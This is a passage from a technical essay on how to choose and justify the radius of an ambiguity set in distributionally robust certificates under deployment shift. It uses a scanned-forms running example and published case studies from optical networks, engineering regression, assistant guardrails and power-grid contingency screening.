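q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the office with 20% handwritten forms, the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, which implies a divergence of at least 0.144. A ball with a smaller radius could not have contained Q. The actual divergence is 0.298, so the bound from the error rates is about half the true value.

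The formula works for any event defined the same way on both data sets, such as a prediction interval missing the true value. Retraining the model or recalibrating its intervals in between changes the event, so the bound no longer holds. When several models face the same shift, the largest of their lower bounds applies. For small samples, the analyst should replace p with an upper confidence limit and q with a lower one.

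The divergences below are calculations from published rates. The studies themselves do not report them.

### A network after an upgrade

Operators of optical networks need to know whether a planned connection will have a clear enough signal. In *Conformal Risk Control for QoT-Aware Lightpath Feasibility Under Technology-Driven Domain Shift*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the signal-to-noise ratio from features such as path length and the number of active channels. They used public data on nine configurations of one network, training on one configuration and testing on another with different fibre, amplifiers or switches.

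One of their baselines predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles and uses the range between them as a 90% band. The band has no proven coverage guarantee, but the lower bound on divergence doesn't require one. The bands covered 89.64% of held-out source cases and, on average over 17 changes of technology, 29.70% of the new cases. This rise in miscoverage from 10.4% to 70.3% implies an average divergence of at least 1.02 nats. At that radius, a 1% error rate in the running example could rise to 36%.

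The average hides large differences between the upgrades.

| What changed | Coverage after the change | Smallest possible KL divergence | Worst case for a 1% error rate at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches only (6 changes) | 79% to 86% | 0.006 to 0.050 | 2.3% to 5.5% |
| Fibre only (3 changes) | 3% to 4% | 2.0 to 2.1 | about 59% |
| Amplifiers, alone or with other parts (8 changes) | 0% | 2.27 | 63% |

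Even the mildest change of switches required a radius about 46 times the sampling-error radius. For the amplifiers, the lower bound is at its maximum, ln(1/0.1036), or 2.27. The formula gives this value whenever every band misses, however far the true values have moved.

The fibre upgrades also show that a shift can be hard to detect from the inputs alone. Rezaei and colleagues scored each feature by multiplying the shift in its distribution by the change in its relation to the signal. The scores were negligible for the fibre upgrades because the features' distributions barely changed, even though their relation to the signal did. Jin and colleagues' rule assumes that the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift, and an analyst who made that assumption here would have allowed for almost no change.

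With at least 1,000 labelled cases from the new configuration, a conformal method reached 90% coverage in all 170 trials. With 500, it could produce a band in only 107 trials. With the full calibration sets, the bands averaged 2.24 decibels wide, compared with 0.21 for the source-only bands.

### Engineering models outside their training range

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 ways of producing 95% prediction intervals on seven public data sets. Each method is tested on a random split, on a soft shift that overlaps the training data, and on a hard shift to conditions with little or no training data. In one hard shift, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old predict the strength of older concrete.

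On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every data set. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Average coverage for ordinary split conformal prediction fell from 96% to 48%, which implies an average divergence of at least 1.0 nat.

For five of the data sets, the true divergence is infinite because the training and deployment conditions do not overlap. The lower bound remains finite even when nearly every interval fails. On a building-heating data set, split conformal prediction covered 3% of the cases with more glazing than any training case, which implies a divergence of at least 2.7 nats. A ball of radius 2.7 would still exclude the distribution of these buildings.

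The most realistic test concerns an air-quality sensor beside a road in Italy. Lawal and colleagues trained models on readings from before 1 December 2004 and applied them to the following winter. In an illustrative run, the Gaussian process regression intervals covered 69% to 74% of readings in each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% of held-out readings from the earlier period. These rates imply a divergence of at least 0.17 nats in the month with the highest coverage and at least 0.26 nats in the month with the lowest, roughly five and seven times the running example's tolerance of 0.0347.

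A much smaller shift can also reduce coverage. Using data on aircraft engines, the researchers calibrated split conformal prediction on random rows, so the calibration set included engines the model had seen in training. Coverage on new engines with the same type of fault was 90% instead of 95%. The shift from familiar to new engines was therefore at least 0.02 nats, even though the operating conditions stayed the same. When the researchers set aside whole engines for calibration, coverage was 96%.

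Lawal and colleagues also tested whether gains from tuning on source data carry over to shifted data. Improvements in validation scores predicted improvements under soft shift (rank correlation 0.40) but not under hard shift (0.04). They tuned model settings rather than a robustness radius, but the result is still a reason to doubt a radius chosen by cross-validation on source data if the model will be used beyond that data.

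### What reweighting and monitoring recover

If only the mix of inputs changes, an operator can give more weight to the source cases that resemble deployment. *Available Guardrails* tests this on a guardrail that answers a request only when the prediction looks reliable. The certificate covers precision, the share of answered requests that the model gets right, with a default target of 90%.

The experiments use CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Out-of-scope requests, which the assistant has no function for, make up 6.25% of the pool used for certification and 18.18% of the official test set. That difference alone implies a divergence of at least 0.083 nats, more than twice the running example's tolerance.

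When the researchers raised the out-of-scope share to 30%, the old guardrail's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact change in the mix restored it to 93.5%, but the guardrail then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, the guardrail answered 68.7% of requests, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

Conditional shift was harder to repair. The researchers turned some confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs, so weights based on the inputs could not help. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, with 51.7% of requests answered. At 10%, no run produced a certificate.

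Monitoring was also slow. The monitor obtained labels for 5% of traffic and checked for a change at 40 points. It detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. A shift of that severity could use up most of the scanned-forms model's margin of 3.82 percentage points. The researchers constructed these shifts, so the results show how well the repairs work but not how often operators need them.

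Lawal and colleagues found a similar drawback. Their weighted conformal method gives no interval when too few calibration cases resemble the new ones. Under hard shift, this happened in 85% of cases on average. Under soft shift, it happened in 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated ones, so better weights would not have helped much. The main limitation was the small number of relevant calibration cases. Withholding an interval is sensible when the calibration data contain nothing relevant, but someone else then has to decide those cases.

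### Why these numbers do not give a typical radius

Published failures are a selected sample, partly because operators whose models keep working have less reason to write papers about them. Lawal and colleagues also placed their hard shifts where source data are scarce or absent, and Rezaei and colleagues chose technology changes that they expected to disrupt predictions. We therefore cannot use these results to estimate how often a deployment moves more than 0.0347 nats from its source. When researchers tried to repeat the original conditions, as with the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, the lost coverage implies a shift of only about 0.04 nats.

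Each lower bound can also be far below the full shift. In Lawal and colleagues' soft shift, the log of the density ratio rises by 1.5 for each standard deviation of a variable such as temperature. If that variable is normally distributed, the KL divergence is about 0.8 nats. But the coverage of split conformal prediction fell from 95% to 89%, which gives a lower bound of only 0.03 nats.

The recorded shifts are probably larger than typical ones because of how they were selected, but the method underestimates the size of each. Nobody knows whether these two biases cancel. A radius also doesn't carry over from one application to another. For example, a shift of at least 2.27 nats from an amplifier upgrade is no evidence of how much handwriting will shift in a new office.

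### Does training for the worst case help?

Even if a certificate fails, robust training might still reduce the loss of accuracy, though this may depend on the kind of shift. In the 2023 paper behind the WhyShift benchmark, Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong called for a language to describe distribution shifts, using tabular data sets as illustrations. The engineering results support the need for such a language. Average coverage was 46% when models had to extrapolate and 81% when mainly the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, a larger difference than most of those between methods.

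*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares robust and ordinary training on five tabular data sets. The table gives average scores for methods that are not given each case's group. Higher scores are better.

| Training method | Mean score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
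| Robust training, conditional value at risk | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Robust training, chi-squared ball | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Robust training, KL ball | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Compared with the ordinary network, chi-squared training raised the worst score by 3.1 points and lowered the mean by 2.1. KL training did worse than the ordinary network on both measures. It raised the worst score from 50.1 to 59.7 on a data set about online shoppers, but lowered it from 28.5 to 19.4 on one about credit defaults. Ordinary boosted trees beat two of the three robust methods on the worst score. An operator could not have relied on a robust method to improve results.

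*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) is more favourable. It introduces a robust training method called ALSO and compares it with standard training and four other robust methods on 14 tabular data sets. ALSO performed best on most of them. However, the researchers chose data sets with features that suit robust methods, including class imbalance and extreme outcomes as well as shifts between training and test data, so the overall result does not measure the benefit under shift alone. The result also comes from ALSO's developers.

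### Auditing fresh cases instead

Power grid operators check whether the grid would survive the loss of any single line. Fully simulating every outage after each control decision takes too long, so they score the danger with a quick approximation and skip the outages that look safe. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) asks how to limit the share of skipped outages that would overload a line.

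A threshold calibrated on past data was meant to keep dangerous outages to at most 15% of those skipped. Under heavier loads, the limit held on one of three public test systems, but the share reached 50% to 86% on the other two. Those shares imply a divergence of at least 0.34 to 1.25 nats among the skipped outages. Adjusting the threshold as results came in was not enough, because under stress the approximation rated 97% of the dangerous outages on the largest system as safe.

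Manoharan therefore gives up on carrying the old certificate over. For each control decision, his method does the following:

1. Score every outage with the quick approximation.
2. Draw a random sample of the outages and simulate them in full.
3. Start with the strictest threshold and compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the overload rate among sampled outages below it. Loosen the threshold step by step, and stop before the bound exceeds 15%.
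4. Simulate every outage above the final threshold and skip the unsampled ones below it.

The guarantee needs no radius, because the sample comes from the same list of outages that the certificate covers. With 90% confidence, at most 15% of all outages below the threshold would cause an overload. For the outages below the threshold that nobody simulated, the limit is about 19% if the sample includes a fifth of the outages below the threshold. A poor approximation means the method requires more computation, but it does not invalidate the guarantee.

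In the tests, the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full simulations per decision, but it avoided fewer when conditions changed sharply. In one experiment, a controller that minimised cost without considering outages raised the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%, a shift of at least 0.20 nats. The threshold calibrated on the old controller let through 16.6%. The audited method let through only 4.3% but had to run 84% of the simulations.

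The certificate limits a rate, so an individual skipped outage can still be dangerous. It covers overheating lines but not voltage problems. Manoharan tested it on public grid models, without a learned controller.

The approach also requires learning the truth before acting. A grid operator can run a simulation, but the office with scanned forms would need people to read a random sample of each large batch before releasing the results. If they found at most 4 errors in 181 forms, they could be 95% confident that the batch met the 5% limit. A model with a 1% error rate would pass this check about 96% of the time, while one with a 10% error rate, as in the handwriting-heavy office, would almost never pass.

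## Does choosing a radius remove the untestable assumption or move it?

Choosing a radius replaces the assumption that Q equals P with the assumption that Q lies within a certain distance of P. The new assumption is weaker and so easier to believe, but source data cannot test it either. An operator who has people read a random sample of each batch can do without a radius, but anyone who certifies a model before deployment data exist needs one, or some other description of what deployment can look like.

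### Why source data cannot test membership

The argument has three steps:

1. A robust certificate covers deployment only if Q lies in the ambiguity set. The error may happen to stay below the bound for a Q outside the set, but the certificate does not prove that it will.
2. The source data have the same distribution whatever Q is.
3. Therefore, no test that uses only source data can establish whether Q lies in the set.

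The third step follows from the earlier comparison of two offices with the same source and different deployments. Suppose the analyst uses a KL ball of radius 0.027, which just contains the office with 6% handwritten forms and excludes the one with 20%. Any procedure that uses only source cases to classify an office as inside or outside the ball has the same probability of returning "inside" for both offices. If it correctly places the first office inside 95% of the time, it also places the second inside 95% of the time, which is wrong.

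Economists call this an identification problem. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) contrasts it with statistical imprecision, which disappears as the sample grows, and credits Tjalling Koopmans with formalising the distinction in 1949. A deployment-shift radius deals with an identification problem, whereas a sampling-error radius deals with imprecision.

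Research on domain adaptation, which transfers models from one population (the source) to another, has a similar result for new kinds of cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a region of inputs that has zero probability in the source population. Two possible deployment populations can then match on everything that source data can show but have different labels in that region. Suppose the region contains 30% of deployment cases, there are two possible labels, and the two populations have opposite labels for every case in the region. Each answer there is right in one population and wrong in the other, so any model trained only on source data has an error rate of at least 15% in one of them.

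### What every informative bound leaves out

Choosing a set large enough to contain every possible Q avoids the problem but makes the bound vacuous. If a model errs at all on P, there is a distribution made up entirely of its errors, on which its error rate is 100%. Any set that gives a bound below 100% must exclude that distribution.

For the model with a 1% error rate, the errors-only distribution is 4.6 nats from P, but a 5% certificate must also exclude much closer distributions. If slightly more than 4.04% of deployment cases come from the errors-only distribution and the rest from P, the error rate exceeds 5%. That mixture is only about 0.0413 nats from P and contains no new kind of form. The analyst cannot use source data to rule it out in deployment and so has to exclude it by assumption, whatever the shape of the set.

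The argument changes slightly for a model that makes no errors on P, such as the Colored MNIST classifier. Any informative certificate for that classifier has to exclude digits in the swapped colour. A bound needs no exclusions only if the model is right in every possible case, and showing this requires a proof about the model and the task, because a sample can't establish it.

Manski's treatment of missing data leads to the same conclusion. Suppose people check 60% of an office's forms and find errors in 1% of them, and nobody knows why the other 40% went unchecked. The error rate among the unchecked forms could be anything, so the overall rate lies between 0.6% and 40.6%. Before deployment nobody has checked any forms, so the interval runs from 0% to 100%. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later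 considered the resulting values too large to be useful. A radius can narrow the interval, but only by assuming a limit on the shift.

### A weaker assumption at a stated price

A defender of robust certificates can accept all this and still argue that "Q lies within 0.027 nats of P" is easier to believe than "Q equals P", since it is implied by "Q equals P" and so is at least as likely to be true. Giving results for sets of increasing size also lets readers choose their own assumption. The table starts from the 95% upper bound of 1.18%.

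| KL radius (nats) | Robust certificate | Largest handwritten share in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.18% | 2% |
| 0.027 | 4.4% | 6% |
| 0.0347 | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 11% |
| 0.298 | 16.6% | 20% |
| 4.44 | 100% | 100% |

Manski calls the principle behind this trade-off, which he introduced in 2003, the Law of Decreasing Credibility: "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the ..." Someone who accepts only the weakest assumption in the table learns nothing about the error, while accepting a stronger one gives a tighter bound but leaves more to defend. Manski argues that people who disagree about strong assumptions can still agree on weaker ones. A cautious regulator and an optimistic developer might both accept a radius of 0.298, even if only the developer accepts 0.027.

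The law ranks two assumptions only when one implies the other, so it cannot rank a KL ball against a causal set if neither contains the other. It also does not measure how much credibility a larger radius adds. In the optical network, new amplifiers caused a shift of at least 2.27 nats, so a radius of 0.03 would have been no more useful than a radius of zero.

Publishing the whole curve can also bias the choice of radius, because a developer who sees that the certificate passes up to 0.0347 nats may decide that 0.03 is reasonable. Manski lists choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion among the bad practices in policy analysis. An operator can guard against this by asking someone to set the radius before anyone calculates the bound.

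### A conditional claim and a decision

Reporting a tolerance seems to avoid the untestable assumption altogether. The statement "if Q lies within 0.0347 nats of P, the error is at most 5%" can be true even if Q lies much farther away. It holds with 95% confidence over the draw of the source sample, and an analyst can publish it without assuming anything about deployment.

But the operator has to decide whether to install the model. Manski describes ways to decide without assigning probabilities to the possible deployments. One is minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible gap between the cost of a decision and the cost of the best decision in hindsight. For example, suppose people can read 100 forms without mistakes for the same cost as 5 misread forms. The operator can split the forms at random between these people and the model.

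Let δ be the share of forms that goes to the model. If the model makes no errors, the regret per 100 forms is 5(1 − δ), because people read forms that the model could have read for nothing. If its error rate is 16.6%, the regret is 11.6δ. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at δ = 30%. The table gives the same calculation for three sets of deployments.

| Deployments considered | Possible error rates | Share of forms for the model |
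|---|---|---|
| KL divergence up to 0.0347 | 0% to 5% | 100% |
| KL divergence up to 0.298 | 0% to 16.6% | 30% |
| All distributions | 0% to 100% | 5% |

Every row uses the same decision rule, but the answer ranges from 5% to 100% because the set changes. Manski calls the list of possible states subjective but not arbitrary, and wants research to give it a partly objective basis. He also notes that decision theory does not deal with possibilities that nobody has thought to list.

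Choosing the decision with the largest tolerance still requires choosing a set. Info-gap theory recommends the decision that meets a stated requirement over the widest range of uncertainty. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) shows that, under mild conditions, info-gap solutions coincide with worst-case solutions for a family of sets of increasing size. Critics object that this range is measured from an initial estimate, so it gives little reassurance if the estimate is poor. Likewise, a tolerance measured from P gives little reassurance if the deployment distribution is very different from P.

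### The radius as a preference

Some researchers do not treat the radius as a claim about Q at all. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, read it as a preference between low average cost and low sensitivity to errors in the model. For a small radius ε,

worst-case mean cost ≈ mean cost + g(ε) · S

where g is an increasing function and S, the worst-case sensitivity, measures how fast the mean cost can rise as the distribution moves away from P. A larger radius puts more weight on S. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that there is no "correct" radius, because the right trade-off depends on the decision-maker and the application.

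Their example is a shop whose demand is usually low but occasionally very high. With a chi-squared ball, S is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. A radius of 0.114 lowers S from 211 to 190 but reduces expected profit from 13.2 to 10.3. The owner can use these numbers to decide, without predicting any shift, whether the extra stability is worth losing 22% of the expected profit.

Other papers translate the radius into terms that a decision-maker may find easier to judge:

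- *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) gives the example of a portfolio manager for whom a radius of 0.01 amounts to requiring at most a 2% chance of a return below −13%.
- *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) limits the probability that a programme exceeds its budget. Its set contains every distribution whose cumulative probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most r. The worst of these moves a share r of cases from just below the budget to just above it. Allowing a 20% chance of an overrun with r = 0.05 is therefore the same as allowing 15% with no radius. The paper points out that Wasserstein balls do not simplify in this way.

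The running example has a similar equivalence. An operator who requires a source bound of at most 3% approves exactly the same models as one who requires at most 5% throughout a total variation ball of radius 0.02. The first may just want a safety margin, while the second claims that the shift will be no larger than 0.02. If that claim is true, the second operator has a certificate for deployment. The first has none, because a preference for a margin is neither true nor false and so cannot establish that Q lies in the ball.

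Kuhn and colleagues use both readings. They define an ambiguity set as the distributions consistent with the available information, which is a claim about the world. They also defend the worst-case criterion by citing findings from psychology and neuroscience that many people dislike ambiguity, which is an argument from preference. Either reading can justify designing a robust model, but a certificate requires the claim about the world.

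### Evidence for a set

Records from earlier offices can support a radius only if the next office is exchangeable with those offices. Exchangeability then replaces the radius as the untestable assumption, because the records would look the same whether or not it held.

*Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) moves the assumption into estimates of how likely each feature is to shift. The user supplies these estimates and picks a number θ between 0 and 1, which sets the radius to −log θ. Values near 0 mean full robustness and 1 means none. For numerical features, the method assumes that shifts follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero, so increases and decreases are equally likely. Scans that grow fainter every year as a scanner ages would violate this. In the paper's experiments, the trained models performed well even when the estimated probabilities were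 imprecise. This supports using the method for training, but a certificate would still depend on the estimates.

A radius can sometimes be derived from how a system works. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024) remarks that designers usually treat the radius as a constant they choose. In the problem it studies, the controller influences the conditions the system will meet, so the paper makes both the centre and the radius of the set depend on the controller. The set then contains the true distribution if a technical assumption about the disturbances holds. Engineers may be able to check such an assumption on the physical system, but they could hardly check an arbitrary constant that way.

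Causal structure similarly replaces one number with several claims. The earlier certificate for changes in the mix of forms requires the handwritten share to stay at or below 8.7% and the misread rate for each type of form, handwritten or printed, to stay unchanged. Once the office is running, a clerk can check the first claim by counting forms. To check the second, people have to read a sample of forms and compare their answers with the model's. The assumptions remain, but the operator knows what to check and what data each check needs.

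### What deployment data can settle

Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, write that a worst-case procedure tolerates uncertainty instead of reducing it. Labelled deployment data can reduce it. If people read 59 randomly chosen forms from the new office and find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 5%. This test requires no radius, divergence or source data, but a model with a 1% error rate would pass it only about 55% of the time. Such a model would pass the earlier check, which allows up to 4 errors in 181 forms, far more often.

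Unlabelled deployment data show the new mix of inputs, which no amount of source data can do. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an impossibility result that holds even if no case is more than twice as frequent in deployment as in the source. That limit does not show which cases become more frequent. But unlabelled data do not show whether the correct answers have changed. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that a conditional shift requires labelled data from both populations.

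*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without further restrictions on the classifier, an analyst can determine its deployment accuracy only if assumptions about the shift fix the distribution of labels given inputs. This holds even if the analyst knows the source distribution and the deployment inputs perfectly.

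They illustrate this with two common assumptions that give different error rates for the same data. A simpler version uses a medical test. In the source, 10% of patients are sick, and the test is positive for 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A model that calls every positive patient sick has an error rate of 11%. In deployment, the share of positive tests rises from 17% to 31%.

| Assumption | What stays the same | Deployment error |
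|---|---|---|
| Label shift | how often sick and healthy patients test positive | 13% |
| Covariate shift | how often patients with each test result are sick | 18% |

With a limit of 15%, the model passes under one assumption and fails under the other. More unlabelled test results would not settle which assumption is right.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate of the error rate, called Average Thresholded Confidence. In the scanned-forms example, the model misreads 1% of the source forms, so the analyst finds the confidence score below which 1% of those forms fall. If 6% of the new office's forms fall below that score, the predicted error rate is 6%. In their experiments on image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But if the office adopts a new rule for filling in a field and the forms look the same, the prediction stays at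 1%, no matter how many answers are now wrong. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like every other, must fail on some shifts.

*From Approximation to Emergence* mentions another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, as a recent response to these impossibility results. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data, and must either return a predictor with low error or reject the deployment sample. Rejection is useful when the new inputs look unfamiliar, but the learner cannot detect changed labels on familiar inputs. The guarantee therefore still needs some assumption connecting the labels in the two populations.

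A radius is still useful after deployment begins when labels arrive too late, for example because a patient's diagnosis takes months to confirm. It is also useful between samples. If people check 1,000 forms in January and find 10 errors, the error rate for January is at most 1.7% with 95% confidence. This leaves a total variation margin of 3.3 percentage points for changes before the next check, but people must again assume that future changes will stay within that margin.

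The third is performance within groups, where a radius may need no assumption about Q. With a source error of at most 1.18%, the density-ratio cap implies an error rate of at most 5% for any group that makes up at least 23.6% of the source forms. The set contains each such group's distribution by definition, so the relocation argument does not apply until the operator assumes that a future office will resemble one of these groups.

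### Choices besides the radius

The assumption also includes the type of distance, which matters as much as the radius. At a radius of 0.1, the running example meets its limit with chi-squared divergence but not with KL or total variation. Changing the type of set can even reverse the recommended decision. In Gotoh and colleagues' shop example, minimising average cost on the sample leads to an order of 24 units. A chi-squared ball of radius 1.7 raises the order to 44, while a density-ratio cap of 1.45 lowers it to 18. Near P, the cap takes probability away from the cheapest outcomes, so its sensitivity is the gap between the mean cost and the lowest cost. Reducing that gap makes the rare, expensive shortages worse. As a result, the cap's order of 18 is less robust by the chi-squared measure than the ordinary order of 24.

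The choice of distance also involves an assumption about extreme losses. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) studies a set of distributions that uses total variation for the shift and KL divergence for sampling error. As in Huber's model, any shift above zero makes the estimated loss infinite if losses have no upper limit. An analyst who switches to a KL ball may get a finite estimate, but only by assuming that no new extreme cases will appear.

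The analyst must also choose the ball's centre. Zhou and colleagues compare balls centred on the predictions of an original model, those of a retrained model, and their own corrected predictions. They also test the corrected centre with a radius of zero, which separates the effect of a better centre from that of a larger set. For the forms, a KL radius of 0.027 around the source gives a worst-case error of 4.1% before sampling error. If the analyst expects 4% handwritten forms and centres the ball on that mix, the same radius gives 6.0%. A Wasserstein ball also requires choosing a ground metric and its units.

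### What a certificate should report

A useful report would separate the statements that source data support from those about deployment. The table shows a proposed format, filled in for the running example.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Source data and source error | 100 errors in 10,000 independent forms, 2% of them handwritten; error at most 1.18% under P with 95% confidence |
| Tolerance for the 5% limit, on several scales | total variation of 0.0382, density ratio of 4.24, KL divergence of 0.0347 |
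| Ambiguity set and certificate | KL ball of radius 0.027 centred on P; error at most 4.4% |
| Grounds for the set | the office manager expects at most 6% handwritten forms and no other change; the manager gave this limit before anyone calculated the certificate |
| Deployments outside the set | an office with 20% handwritten forms, where the error would be 10%; a form layout absent from the source; a new rule that changes previously unambiguous answers |
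| Checks in deployment | count handwritten forms every week; have people read 181 random forms before launch and every month |
| Response to a failed check | if more than 6% of forms are handwritten or the sample contains more than 4 errors, people read all forms until the analyst issues a new certificate |

The first two items hold whatever happens in deployment. The certificate in the third depends on the grounds in the fourth, so a reader who doubts the manager's estimate can compare another estimate with the tolerances. The list of excluded deployments should contain concrete cases, because an office manager is more likely to recognise a planned change of layout than to realise that it causes a shift with infinite KL divergence.

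The analyst could also replace the KL ball with the causal set, which gives a tighter certificate. The grounds would then have to include the claim that the misread rates for handwritten and printed forms each stay the same, and the monthly sample would need enough handwritten forms to check it. If 6% of forms are handwritten, a random sample of 181 contains only about 11 of them.
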